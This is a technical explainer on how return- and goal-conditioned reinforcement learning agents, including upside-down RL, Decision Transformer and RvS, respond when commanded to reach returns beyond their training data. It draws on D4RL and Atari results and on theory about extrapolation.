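# Commanding goal-conditioned agents with returns or goals beyond their training data

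## Agents that take a return or a goal as input

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act from numerical feedback. At every time step the agent observes a *state* (for a simulated walking robot, the positions and speeds of its joints), takes an *action* (a torque on each joint) and receives a *reward*, a single number. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states, actions and rewards in one episode. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode, and the *return-to-go* is the sum from step t onward, gₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … up to the last reward. A *policy* is the rule, now usually a neural network, that turns a state into an action or into probabilities over actions.

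Most reinforcement learning methods search for the policy with the highest expected return. A smaller family of methods takes the desired outcome as an input instead. The user gives the agent a *command*, such as "collect a return of 90 by the end of the episode" or "get to the far corner of the maze", and the policy picks actions that should bring about that outcome. In principle, one network can therefore perform well or badly depending on the command. A policy is *return-conditioned* if the command specifies a return, called the *target return*, and *goal-conditioned* if it specifies a state to reach.

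A user can ask an agent for a higher return than any in its training data, or tell it to reach a goal behind a locked door. The agent's response depends heavily on how it learned to follow commands.

### Hindsight relabelling

Training needs examples of commands paired with the right response. Researchers lack these, but they do have recorded behaviour, much of it mediocre. *Hindsight relabelling* turns these records into examples by treating whatever outcome a trajectory achieved as the one that was commanded. If a robot staggered forward and fell over with a return of 12, its trajectory is a good example of how to get a return of 12, even though the robot walked badly. Each step of each trajectory yields a training pair, with the state and the outcome that followed as the input and the action the agent took as the correct answer. The rest is ordinary supervised learning, as used to train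 image classifiers.

The same trick works for goals, since any state that the trajectory visits later can serve as the goal for the current step. *All You Need Is Supervised Learning* (Arulkumaran, Ashley and colleagues, 2022) describes the general case, in which the command can be anything computable from the data. With no command, the method reduces to *behavioural cloning*, which simply imitates the recorded actions.

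The clearest small example comes from Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*. The name refers to a swap: conventional methods take an action as input and predict the return, while this one takes the return as input and predicts the action. A command here has two parts, a desired return R and a desired horizon H, the number of steps in which to collect it. With few states and actions, the policy needs no network at all, only counting:

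B(a | s, R, H) = Nₐ(s, R, H) / N(s, R, H)

N is the number of stretches of recorded behaviour that start in state s, last H steps and have rewards that add up to R. Nₐ is the number of those stretches that begin with action a.

Their toy environment has four states. From s₀, action a₁ leads to s₁ with a reward of 2, and action a₂ leads to s₂ with a reward of 1. From s₁, action a₃ leads to s₃ and costs 1. The episode ends in s₂ or s₃. If the data hold every possible trajectory, the counts reduce to this table:

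| State | Desired return | Steps | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | 2 | 1 | a₁ |
| s₀ | 1 | 1 | a₂ |
| s₀ | 1 | 2 | a₁ |
| s₁ | −1 | 1 | a₃ |

In s₀, the agent should take a₁ to get a return of 2 in one step and a₂ to get a return of 1 in one step. To get a return of 1 in two steps, it should take a₁, because the first step earns 2 and the second loses 1. If a₂ also gave a reward of 2, both actions would fit the first row, and the formula would split the probability between them.

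The table has no row for a return of 3 in one step from s₀, so N is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. Srivastava and colleagues expected such gaps to be common when experience is limited or states are continuous, which is one of their reasons for replacing the table with a neural network. A network produces an action for every input, including commands that no trajectory in the data fulfils. They saw this as an advantage. In their example, an agent that has hit a ball a few times and observed how fast it goes should be able to work out that more speed takes a harder hit.

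### The loop at test time

Once training is over, the agent runs a short loop:

1. The user sets the target return and, in upside-down reinforcement learning, the horizon.
2. The network reads the state and the command, and the agent takes the action it outputs.
3. The program subtracts the reward just received from the target, and one from the horizon.
4. The loop repeats from step 2 with the new state and the new command, until the episode ends.

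In the toy environment, an agent starts in s₀ with a command to get a return of 1 in two steps. The table gives a₁, which has a reward of 2 and leads to s₁. Subtracting that reward leaves a command of −1 in one step, for which the table gives a₃. The total return is 1, as commanded.

The subtraction keeps changing the command, and a penalty of 5 raises the remaining target by 5. After enough penalties, the agent is aiming for a return that it cannot get from any state, although the user's original request was modest. Srivastava and colleagues encountered this problem in LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and during evaluation they capped the running target at an estimate of the highest return the environment allows.

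### Upside-down reinforcement learning, Decision Transformer and RvS

Much of the evidence on out-of-range commands comes from variants of three designs. The designs share the relabelling and the loop, but differ in where the data come from, what information the network receives and how the command enters it.

Srivastava and colleagues' agents gather their own data. They start with random behaviour, train on it, act again under new commands and keep only the best trajectories found so far. The networks are small, and getting them to follow commands was tricky. Joining the command to the state as one long input gave very inconsistent results, so the researchers used a layer in which the command multiplies the other signals and can hardly fail to affect the output.

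*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) instead trains a transformer on a fixed dataset. It represents each trajectory as a repeating sequence of return-to-go, state and action. The model reads a window of recent steps (30 for most of the paper's Atari games) and learns to predict the next action. At test time the user sets the first return-to-go to the target return, and the loop subtracts each reward as the agent receives it. For expert behaviour, the paper suggests setting the target to the highest possible return.

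*RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021), short for reinforcement learning via supervised learning, achieved competitive scores without a transformer. It uses a multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network, with two hidden layers of 1,024 units. The network takes the current state and the command as one joined input and outputs an action, with no memory of earlier steps. When the command is a return, the program divides the return-to-go by the number of steps left, gₜ / (H − t + 1), where H is the maximum length of an episode, and recomputes this average after every reward. On simulated locomotion, RvS averaged 54.7 points and Decision Transformer averaged 57.0, on a scale where 100 is expert level.

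In the same paper, RvS scored 53.5 on average in a set of mazes when the command was a location and 25.6 when it was a return, which is a reason to be careful about treating returns and goals as interchangeable commands. Emmons and colleagues speculate that the spatial information in a goal helps the network generalise.

### The D4RL locomotion datasets

Learning from a fixed dataset, with no chance to try anything out, goes by the name of *offline* reinforcement learning. The policy that generated the data is the *behaviour policy*; it may be unknown, and it may be a mixture of several. The usual test bed is the benchmark that Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, released. Its locomotion part has three simulated robots (Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d), and for each robot three datasets come up again and again:

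- **Medium**: one million steps from a single policy whose training the researchers stopped early.
- **Medium-replay**: everything that the learning agent did on its way to the medium level, from its first flailing onward. In the original release this is about 100,000 to 200,000 steps, depending on the robot.
- **Medium-expert**: two million steps, half of them from an expert policy and half from a weaker one.

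Scores are normalised as 100 × (score − random score) / (expert score − random score), so random actions get 0 and the reference expert gets 100. Target returns often appear on the same scale.

Chen and colleagues put the medium policy at about one third of expert performance, but this is a rough estimate. Policies that Emmons and colleagues trained on the medium data with plain behavioural cloning scored 42.6 on HalfCheetah, 52.9 on Hopper and 75.3 on Walker2d, which suggests that the Walker2d medium policy in particular is much better than the estimate implies. A target of 100 therefore exceeds the typical medium trajectory's score by very different amounts on the three robots.

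The datasets are old for the field but still used. *Minari* (2026), a maintained library of reinforcement learning data, hosts 31 D4RL datasets, and *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) uses the medium and medium-expert versions for all three robots.

### Absent from the data, or impossible

"The agent can't do that" can mean that nothing like the command appears in the training data, or that the command is impossible. People often confuse the two, but a command can be possible when nothing like it appears in the data, and impossible even when something similar does.

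A command is *off-support* if it never occurs with the current state in the training data. A command is *infeasible* if no policy available to the agent can fulfil it from the current state with the required probability.

The toy environment can show all four combinations with two changes. First, the dataset no longer contains any trajectories that start with a₁. Second, s₁ has an extra action, a₄, that yields 10 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise, and the dataset includes one trajectory in which it yielded 10. We require a command to succeed at least 90% of the time.

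- *In the data and feasible.* From s₀, get 1 in one step. Action a₂ does it, and the data show it.
- *Off-support but feasible.* From s₀, get 2 in one step. Action a₁ would pay this every time, but no surviving trajectory tries it.
- *In the data but infeasible.* From s₁, get 10 in one step. The lucky win is on record, and nothing the agent can do will repeat it reliably.
- *Off-support and infeasible.* From s₀, get 50 in one step. No action pays anything like it.

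The lottery problem arises only when outcomes depend on chance. In a deterministic environment, repeating the same actions from the same state produces the same result, so the agent can fulfil any command that its data shows being fulfilled from that state. When outcomes depend on chance, relabelling attributes lucky results to the agent's actions. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that relabelled trajectories show behaviour that *can* fulfil a command, but not necessarily behaviour that usually will. They chose their evaluation commands on the assumption that returns close to observed ones are repeatable, and wrote that in general a method would need an extra component to judge whether a command is feasible.

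The verdict also depends on the probability one demands. Ask for success one time in a hundred and the lottery command becomes feasible.

The benchmarks have less contrived cases. If every trajectory in a Hopper dataset scores below 100, a target of 100 is off-support, but we know it is feasible because the reference expert reached it. A game of Atari Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, so a target return of 30 is infeasible and is off-support for any dataset.

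Checking whether a command has support is easier than checking whether it is feasible, since in principle one can search the data. But in a continuous state space, such as a real robot's, the exact same state almost never recurs, so "off-support" has to mean something like "far from anything in the data", which is a matter of degree. Support also depends on the current state. A return-to-go of 80 may be common at the start of an episode but never appear in the data with ten steps left, and an agent that earns too little reward early on can end up with that command. Feasibility is harder to check because the data alone may not show whether an untried command can be achieved.

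### Why anyone would issue an off-support command

Users ask for returns beyond the training data mostly because the data are not good enough. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) notes that the best trajectory in an offline dataset often falls far below an expert's return, which is what the user wants. An agent asked for the best return in the dataset will achieve at most that return. Asking for more relies on the network having learned how behaviour changes as the return rises, and on it extending that pattern beyond the data. If this worked perfectly, a plot of achieved return against target return (a *response curve*) would continue in a straight line past the end of the data, but measured curves often don't.

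Ordinary evaluations can command returns beyond the training data. Nguyen and colleagues set the target to the expert's return on all nine D4RL locomotion datasets they used, whether or not the data reached that level. On two Atari games with weak data, they set the target to five times the best return in the dataset (2,500 for Qbert and 1,450 for Seaquest). Agents that collect their own data also receive targets above their usual results to make them explore.

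Another, more mundane reason is that somebody has to pick the target return, and there is no way to tell from the dataset which one will work best. Emmons and colleagues tuned it for each task in the simulator and ended up with targets between 40 and 110 on the normalised scale. Nguyen and colleagues object that this defeats the purpose of offline learning, which is to avoid trial runs. A user with no simulator has to guess, and the expert's return is the natural guess.

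## What training settles about a command absent from the data

A trained network produces an action for any target return, including a user's overoptimistic guess. We can start to see how much of that action comes from the data by considering an idealised agent that has unlimited data and fits it perfectly.

### The ideal policy, by Bayes' rule

Under hindsight relabelling, a return-conditioned policy learns to predict which action the behaviour policy took in state s, given that a return of g followed. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, rewrote that probability with Bayes' rule:

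π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

Here β(a | s) is the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a in state s. P(g | s, a) is the probability that a return of g follows after it takes a in s, and P(g | s) is the probability of g from s without conditioning on the action. The ideal policy therefore adjusts the behaviour policy by raising the probability of an action if the commanded return is more likely after that action than from the state overall.

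Suppose a robot takes a long stride 20% of the time. A return of 50 follows 30% of the long strides and 5% of the other steps, so it follows 10% of all steps. Commanded to get 50, the ideal policy takes a long stride with probability 0.2 × 0.3 / 0.1 = 0.6. If the return were equally likely after every action, the ratio 0.3 / 0.1 would become 1 and the policy would copy the recorded behaviour. If the behaviour policy never takes an action, the ideal policy won't take it under any command in the data.

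In the four-state toy environment from the previous section, action a₁ earns 2 from s₀ and action a₂ earns 1. If the behaviour policy chooses each with probability 0.5 and the command is a return of 2 in one step, the formula gives a₁ a probability of 0.5 × 1 / 0.5 = 1 and a₂ a probability of zero. If the command is instead a return of 3 in one step, P(g | s, a) is zero for both actions because neither produces that return, so P(g | s) is also zero. The formula then gives both actions 0.5 × 0 / 0, which is undefined.

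The formula gives 0/0 even though it assumes unlimited data, so more episodes from the same behaviour policy won't help. Counting recorded trajectories gave the same result, but there a small dataset could have been the cause. A feasible command also gives 0/0 if the behaviour policy never fulfils it, so the result doesn't show that a command is impossible.

### Policies that fit the data equally well

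In practice, training adjusts a network to minimise a *loss*, a number that measures how badly its predictions match the data. For policies that output probabilities, Brandfonbrener and colleagues write it as

L(π) = − Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ, g)

where the sum runs over every step of every recorded trajectory, and g is the return that went with that step. Each term evaluates the policy at a state and a return that occurred together. If a pair never occurred, the sum has no term for it, and the policy can do anything there without changing the loss.

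Take a machine with one state, in which the agent chooses a force between 0 and 2. In the data, returns run from 0 to 10, and a return of g always came from a force of g/10. Three policies reproduce these data perfectly:

- The force is g/10 for every command.
- The force is g/10 up to a command of 10 and stays at 1 from there on.
- The force is g/10 up to a command of 10, then falls steadily and reaches 0 at a command of 20.

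These policies apply forces of 2, 1 and 0 when commanded to get 20, and the data give no reason to prefer one over another. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls a target far above the observed returns "an extrapolation request" and notes that the training objective does not constrain the response.

Testing on held-back data, the usual safeguard in machine learning, can't show how an agent will respond to a command absent from the data, because the held-back trajectories cover the same range of returns. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) demonstrates the general problem by training sets of models that perform about equally well on familiar inputs but behave differently on unfamiliar ones. It also warns that a model may do well on unfamiliar inputs by accident. If one agent handles such a command well, that is therefore only weak evidence about another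 agent trained on the same data.

### What decides the response instead

A real network's structure and training make some of the possible policies much more likely than others, but this bias comes from the network rather than the task.

Many simple networks consist of *rectified linear units* (ReLUs), which pass positive inputs through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network computes a function made of finitely many linear pieces, so if one input keeps growing while the others stay fixed, the output eventually follows a straight line. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) shows that the outputs of two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient descent start to follow straight lines almost immediately outside the training range, along directions leading away from the origin.

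If a network like this outputs a torque that rises with the command, the torque may keep rising until the motor reaches its limit. If the network instead scores several actions, the scores generally move apart until one action has a probability near 1. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) recounts an earlier proof that ReLU networks can become arbitrarily confident far from their data. The agent can therefore appear most confident in its action when it has no training data for the command.

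A network of tanh units, which level off at both ends, approaches a constant as its input grows in either direction. *Exactness at Inference* found that a network of GELU units, which are smoothed relatives of the ReLU, diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit grows on one side and goes to zero on the other.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) presents evidence that predictions often drift toward a constant instead as inputs move away from the training data. That constant is often close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For a walking robot, it would be something like the average torque over the whole dataset, and applying that torque constantly would not make the robot walk. This finding is hard to reconcile with straight-line growth as a universal rule. Neither pattern is a safe prediction for a particular agent, because the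 drift is an observed tendency and the straight line is a theorem about one kind of network.

The effect of an unfamiliar command also depends on how it enters the network. A Decision Transformer receives the return as a separate item in a sequence. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that its attention layers, which weigh the items against each other, can give an unfamiliar return little weight and still predict a sensible action from the states. RvS joins the return to the state in a single input, so an extreme value feeds directly into the calculation. When Nguyen and colleagues joined the return and state in a Decision Transformer, it became much more sensitive to the target return.

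Whether a command is unfamiliar can depend on how it is scaled. In a task where episodes last 100 steps and earn about 1 per step, a user might command a return-to-go of 80 with ten steps left. The sum 80 appears often in the training data, but RvS uses the average per remaining step, which is 8, and averages above 1 are rare in training.

*Regularisation*, any addition to training that discourages some solutions, also affects how the agent responds to a command absent from the data. Penalising large weights, for example, tends to make the agent depend less on the command. Nguyen and colleagues add a loss term for returns above those in the data, so that the agent's response to those returns is one they chose rather than an accident of training.

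### How common the commanded return has to be

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also proved when the ideal policy delivers what the user commands. Their Theorem 1 covers episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, so the return can't exceed H. It makes three assumptions:

1. **Return coverage.** From every initial state, the behaviour policy achieves the commanded return with probability at least α.
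2. **Near determinism.** In every state and for every action, the reward or the next state differs from its usual value with probability at most ε.
3. **Consistency.** After each step, the new command equals the old command minus the reward, as in the usual test-time loop.

The average commanded return then exceeds the average achieved return by at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

For H = 10 and ε = 0.001, the bound looks like this:

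| Episodes that reach the commanded return (α) | Largest possible shortfall |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4 |
| 10% | 1.2 |
| 1% | 10.2 |
| 0% | no bound |

The bound in the 1% row is already useless, because it only limits the shortfall to 10.2 and no episode can earn more than 10.

The fewer episodes reach the commanded return, the larger the share of them that could be due to luck. If an episode has ten steps, each with a 0.1% chance of an unusual event, about 1% of episodes contain such an event. If half of all episodes reach the commanded return, at most about 2% of those successes can be due to unusual events. If only 1% reach it, all of them could be, and the policy would be imitating behaviour that normally leads to a different return.

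In a deterministic environment, ε is zero, so the bound is zero for any positive α. A success rate of one in a billion episodes would be enough for the ideal policy, which has unlimited data. At α = 0 the theorem gives no guarantee, however predictable the environment is, because the formula for the policy at that command becomes 0/0, which is undefined. An agent might still do well there, but for reasons the theorem doesn't cover.

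Finite data make rare commands harder still. Theorem 2 in the same paper compares a trained policy with the ideal one and bounds the difference in their expected returns by

(C / α) × H² × √(2L)

L is the mismatch between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the states and returns in the data. C is the largest ratio between how often the ideal policy visits a state and how often the behaviour policy does. The commanded return must now have a probability of at least α in every state, not just at the start.

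The bound divides by α because a network can be badly wrong about a command that accounts for, say, 1% of the data and still have a low average loss. More data helps slowly. The part of the bound that depends on sample size shrinks with the fourth root of the number of trajectories, so halving that part takes 16 times as many trajectories.

These requirements still describe the method's limits. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) cites the 2022 paper when noting that recovering the optimal policy takes strong assumptions.

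### A command that is feasible but almost never on record

Even in a deterministic environment, a large dataset can lack the good returns, as Brandfonbrener and colleagues showed with a small example.

The agent first chooses between two branches. On the better branch, one action gives a reward of 1 each time the agent repeats it, but the behaviour policy picks that action only 10% of the time. On the worse branch, the corresponding action gives a reward of 0.5, and the behaviour policy picks it 50% of the time. A return of k requires k rewarded actions in a row on the better branch or 2k in a row on the worse one. The probability of this is 0.1ᵏ on the better branch and 0.5²ᵏ, or 0.25ᵏ, on the worse one. For a return of 3, the probabilities are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 64.

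Commanding a return of 3 steers the ideal policy toward the worse branch, since most returns of 3 come from there. Only a command above H/2 rules out the worse branch, because that branch cannot produce a return that high. But the behaviour policy reaches such a return at most about once in 10^(H/2) episodes, which is once in ten billion when episodes last H = 20 steps.

In any dataset of realistic size, all the commands that would produce good behaviour are missing from the data. Extrapolating from the commands that are present makes things worse. The odds in favour of the worse branch grow as 2.5ᵏ, so their logarithm is linear in k, and a ReLU network can learn and extend a linear pattern. A network that did so would choose the worse branch with near certainty for commands that only the better branch can fulfil.

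Dynamic programming, the more traditional approach to reinforcement learning, avoids the problem by computing each state's value from the values of the states that follow it. The training data must include each transition, including the rewarded action on the better branch, but no single episode has to contain them all.

The researchers tested the same problem with neural networks and a point moving around a plane. The goal was in the centre, and the data came from a random walk that drifted toward the top right. They compared three ways of rewarding the same movements:

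- With a reward of 1 at the goal and −1 in a ring around it, trajectories with a positive return were very rare. RvS and Decision Transformer never learned to achieve one.
- With a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, both still struggled, though less badly.
- With a reward that rose gradually toward the goal, both did well, though not as well as a strong dynamic programming method.

The gradual reward made even mediocre trajectories informative, since those that went slightly closer to the goal earned slightly higher returns. This is some of the better evidence that these networks can learn about high returns from low ones, though it doesn't show them exceeding the best returns in the data.

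### Falling back on the recorded behaviour

The data may contain all the parts of a good trajectory without containing the whole trajectory. For example, one recording might lead from the start to a junction and another from the junction to the goal. Combining them is called *trajectory stitching*, and it is a natural reason to ask for more than the data contain.

In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' smallest stitching example, half the recorded episodes from the start reach a junction, but they always take the wrong action there. Episodes that begin elsewhere pass through the same junction and take the right action, which earns a reward of 1. No episode from the start ever earns 1, so the action probabilities for a command of 1 at the start are undefined (0/0). Commanding 0 sends the agent to the junction half the time, but it then takes the wrong action because its command is still 0. To get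 the reward, the user would have to change the command from 0 to 1 at the junction, although no reward arrived in between, and even then the agent would succeed only half the time.

A longer memory makes the problem worse. If the policy conditions on the whole history, a return of 1 at the junction is off-support for an agent that came from the start, because no recorded episode combines that history with that return. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) explains theoretically why return-conditioned supervised learning cannot, in general, stitch trajectories together.

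These arguments concern the ideal policy, and a neural network might extrapolate its way past them. Brandfonbrener and colleagues considered that possibility and tested it with the moving point, this time with a wall limiting the routes to the goal. They built two datasets:

- **Stitch-easy** has trajectories that go upward from the start and others that go from the left side of the map to the goal.
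- **Stitch-hard** adds trajectories that go right from the start, which makes going right the most common behaviour there.

RvS appeared to extrapolate on stitch-easy but failed on stitch-hard. On stitch-easy, it mostly achieved the commanded return, which no trajectory from the start had earned. It did almost as well as the dynamic programming methods and better than plain imitation of the highest-return trajectories. On stitch-hard, it did no better than that imitation baseline.

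The researchers concluded that the command had not caused the stitching and that, at the start, the policy fell back on the recorded behaviour. In stitch-easy this meant going up, which happened to lead to states where the data did connect a high return with reaching the goal. In stitch-hard it mostly meant going right. They inferred this from scores, but the contrast between the two datasets is hard to explain if the network had learned how to earn more from the start. They also tuned the target for each dataset and reported the best result, so a poor choice of target is unlikely to explain the difference.

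Decision Transformer failed even on stitch-easy. Its input includes the earlier part of the trajectory, and every recording that began at the start and went up continued to the top of the map, so the model also continued to the top.

An agent that falls back on recorded behaviour is predictable, and if that behaviour is competent, it may be the best available response. But a high score on an off-support command can then reflect a good behaviour policy rather than an agent that follows the command. To avoid relying on the user's guess, *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) estimates the highest return that the data support at each state and uses that as the command. This is enough to stitch trajectories together, and with estimates that cover enough future steps, the method can find the best policy that the data support.

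### When extrapolation can work

Extrapolation can still succeed. Brandfonbrener and colleagues themselves point out that a small, well-structured class of policies can use low-return trajectories to learn about high returns. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of hitting a ball harder to make it go faster. If speed is proportional to impulse, a straight line fitted to a few gentle hits also predicts the impulse needed for speeds beyond those in the data. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* found that ReLU networks extrapolate linear relationships well, and *Exactness at Inference* adds the condition that the training data must be diverse enough.

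The example works because the right action depends on the command through a regular rule, that rule still holds beyond the data, and the network extrapolates in the same form. The recorded hits also vary enough to reveal the rule, and the agent is strong enough to hit the ball as hard as the command requires.

Other tasks break one or more of these conditions. Someone who wants to move at three times walking speed has to run instead of just taking bigger steps. If a dataset contains only walking, the relationship between stride and speed gives no sign that running exists. In the two-branch example above, the rule reverses exactly where the data end.

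Hitting a ball is also a single decision, whereas a locomotion agent has to respond well to an unfamiliar command hundreds of times in a row, and each successful step may take it further from the states in its data. An agent that runs faster than any recorded run soon reaches joint speeds that are absent from the data, so both the state and the command are unfamiliar.

The strongest results come from building the necessary structure into the policy. In *Learning to Extrapolate*, Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023) warn that without further knowledge of the task, an ordinary deep network can perform arbitrarily badly on goals outside the training region. Their method picks a training example as an *anchor* and describes the new goal as that anchor plus a difference. It chooses the anchor so that the difference is similar to those between pairs of training examples, which makes the new goal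 an unseen combination of familiar parts.

Familiar parts alone aren't enough, so the method also assumes that the right output comes from multiplying features of the anchor by features of the difference. For example, if a table has two anchors as columns and two differences as rows, each entry might be a row number times a column number. If the top row is then 2 and 4 and the bottom row starts with 6, the missing entry must be 12. Netanyahu and colleagues prove that, with enough coverage and sufficiently varied features, error on the new combinations is at most a constant times the training error, if the training error is small enough. The constant can be large, and the guarantee doesn't hold without the multiplicative structure.

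*Bilinear Flow Policy* (Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to robots that act from camera images and may have several good ways to do a task. On five simulated manipulation tasks, its policy averaged 79% success for goals outside the demonstrations, 2.63 times the rate of a matched standard policy (about 30%). On two real-world tasks, it improved on the standard policy by an average of 32 percentage points. Useful extrapolation is therefore possible, but the same demonstrations produced much less of it when the network lacked the extra structure.

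Both papers use goals rather than returns as commands, which probably makes the problem easier. The difference between two object positions gives a direction and a distance, which are closely related to how the arm should move. Returns of 60 and 90 differ only by a number, and the agent has to work out from the data which of its movements would earn the extra 30.

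## Achieved return when the commanded return exceeds the data

Training doesn't determine how an agent responds to a target return above those in its data, so researchers have to measure the response. They train an agent once, then run it with a series of target returns, changing nothing else. For each target, they average the achieved return over many episodes (Srivastava and colleagues ran 100) and plot that average against the target. If the average matched every target, this response curve would follow the diagonal.

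### How to read a response curve

Suppose the best episode in a dataset has a return of 60. Up to that point, the agent does what the user asks. These invented numbers illustrate four ways in which the curve might continue:

| Shape | Target 30 | Target 60 | Target 90 | Target 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued tracking | 30 | 60 | 90 | 120 |
| Plateau | 30 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Collapse | 30 | 60 | 25 | 5 |
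| No clear pattern | 30 | 60 | 20 | 75 |

Users who ask for a higher return than the data contain hope that the achieved return will keep tracking the commanded one. Nguyen and colleagues call this the ideal, but consider it hard or even impossible with weak data. In practice, they aim for a plateau, where an overoptimistic target does not lower the achieved return.

An agent that earns 58 at every target also plateaus beyond the data, but it isn't responding to the command at all. To tell the two kinds of plateau apart, one has to look at the left half of the curve, where the data cover the targets.

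Summary statistics can also mislead. If an agent always earns half the return the user commands, the correlation between target and achieved return is 1, even though a target of 100 yields only 50. Averages can also hide scatter. If the target is 50, and half the episodes earn 30 while the other half earn 70, the average equals the target, but every episode misses it by 20.

In upside-down reinforcement learning, the command also includes a number of steps. Srivastava and colleagues noted that it is unclear how to set this number when the target return changes. In some environments, the number follows from the reward per step. In others, they used the same number for every target, so some points on the resulting curves may combine a return and a number of steps that rarely occur together in the data.

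### Early results on LunarLander and Atari

In 2019, Srivastava and colleagues published one of the earliest curves of achieved return against target return. For an agent trained on LunarLander, they found a correlation of about 0.98 between the two. They wanted to know whether the agent had learned to follow commands or just one good way to land. The agent trained only on its best episodes so far, so late in training nearly all its data had high returns, but it could still earn low returns on command.

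The result therefore mostly concerns targets below the agent's best. The cap on the running target during evaluation also limited how far the network's input could exceed the data.

Other agents in the same paper followed the commanded return less closely. In a version of LunarLander that gives the entire reward at the end, the researchers compared two agents trained with the same method but different random seeds. One agent's return rose with the target, while the other's exceeded 200, the level that counts as solving the task, for all but very low targets. Each agent had collected its own data, so the datasets differed as well. Still, a curve from one training run can't be trusted to describe the method in general.

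In TakeCover, by contrast, where the agent dodges fireballs and earns 1 for every step it survives, higher targets did not clearly raise the average return but did increase the spread between episodes. The researchers attribute this to the game, which places monsters at random and gets harder over time. Returns below 200 are impossible, and high averages become progressively more difficult to achieve. Achieved returns can therefore differ from commanded returns because of the environment's limits rather than a fault in the network.

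The 2021 Decision Transformer paper plots achieved return against target return for four Atari games and four robot tasks. Chen and colleagues report that the two were highly correlated on every task and matched almost perfectly on Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. The match on Walker2d can't extend to expert level, though. The robot curves come from medium-replay data, and the paper's benchmark score for Walker2d on that dataset is 66.6, even with a target based on expert performance.

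The paper also claims that Decision Transformer is "sometimes capable of extrapolation". The evidence comes from Seaquest, a submarine game, where the researchers could prompt the model with returns higher than any in the dataset. But the agent played very badly, with a benchmark score of 2.4 on a scale where random play gets 0 and a professional player gets 100. An identical network trained without return input scored 2.1, and both scores varied by several tenths between training runs.

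That comparison is available for all four games, and the targets differ in a useful way. On two games the target was about the best return in the dataset, and on the other two it was about five times as high:

| Game | Target, relative to the best return in the data | Score with the command | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | about 1× | 267.5 | 138.9 |
| Pong | about 1× | 106.1 | 85.2 |
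| Qbert | about 5× | 15.1 | 17.3 |
| Seaquest | about 5× | 2.4 | 2.1 |

Commanding a target return helped on the games where the target was within the data, but made little difference where it exceeded the data. We can't attribute this difference to the targets alone, because the Qbert and Seaquest datasets are also much weaker. In another experiment, the researchers raised the Qbert target from 2,500 to 14,000 and saw no significant change in performance, which looks like a plateau.

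Exceeding the dataset's best return on Seaquest is also poor evidence that the command was responsible. If 1,450 points is five times that best return, the best return is about 290 points, yet the network without a command averaged about 970. Either plain imitation can triple the dataset's best return, or points were counted differently for the two figures.

### RvS and Decision Transformer on Walker2d

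Nguyen and colleagues tested targets beyond the data much more directly. They trained RvS and Decision Transformer on the medium, medium-replay and medium-expert Walker2d datasets, then tried target returns up to and beyond the highest in each dataset.

RvS performed reliably at high targets when trained on medium or medium-expert data. When it was trained on medium-replay data, its return dropped quickly once the target passed a certain point. Decision Transformer's return stayed level on all three datasets. The researchers report similar findings for other environments.

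They blame the collapse on data quality. Most medium-replay trajectories have low returns, so the network gets few examples of how to act when the command is high. This is plausible, but the medium-replay dataset is also much smaller than the others and comes from a series of policies instead of one or two.

That variety suggests another explanation. A single policy produced the whole medium dataset, so the return does little to predict the next action, and a network can fit the data while barely using the return. Medium-replay contains everything from flailing to competent walking, so to fit it the network has to make its actions depend on the return, and an extreme return can then have an extreme effect. On this view, RvS was reliable on medium data partly because it had never learned to respond much to the commanded return. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

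How much the achieved return collapses depends on the task and on how far the commanded return exceeds the data. When commanded to match the expert's return on Walker2d medium-replay, RvS still averaged 54.0 over ten training runs, almost the same as Decision Transformer's 53.4. On HalfCheetah medium-replay, the same command gave RvS an average of −0.4, slightly worse than random actions, while Decision Transformer averaged 34.5.

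RvS also failed on Atari games with weak data. Nguyen and colleagues gave it the same targets as Decision Transformer, five times the best return, and it scored −0.4 on Qbert and 0.2 on Seaquest. Plain imitation, which takes no command, did better on both games, scoring 17.3 and 2.1.

### The attention hypothesis and DT-Concat

The same out-of-range target return can ruin RvS's performance and leave Decision Transformer's unharmed. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that Decision Transformer's attention layers can ignore such a return because it arrives as a separate item, or *token*, while RvS can't because it receives the return and the state as one joined input.

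To test this, Nguyen and colleagues built *DT-Concat*, a Decision Transformer that joins the return and state of each time step into one token. Averaged over ten training runs, the achieved return depended strongly on the target and fell quickly once the target went beyond the data. They take this as confirmation of their hypothesis.

DT-Concat is a better test than comparing Decision Transformer with RvS, because those two designs also differ in size, memory and whether they use the total or average remaining reward. DT-Concat changes little besides the tokens, so it is good evidence that the way the return enters the network matters. It is weaker evidence of why, because it doesn't measure how much attention the return receives.

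The network can't learn to ignore out-of-range returns in particular, because none appear in training. It can learn to give little weight to returns in general, which would also protect it from extreme ones. But then its achieved return should change fairly little with the commanded return within the data too, whereas Chen and colleagues found that Decision Transformer followed commands almost perfectly on Walker2d medium-replay, the dataset where RvS collapsed.

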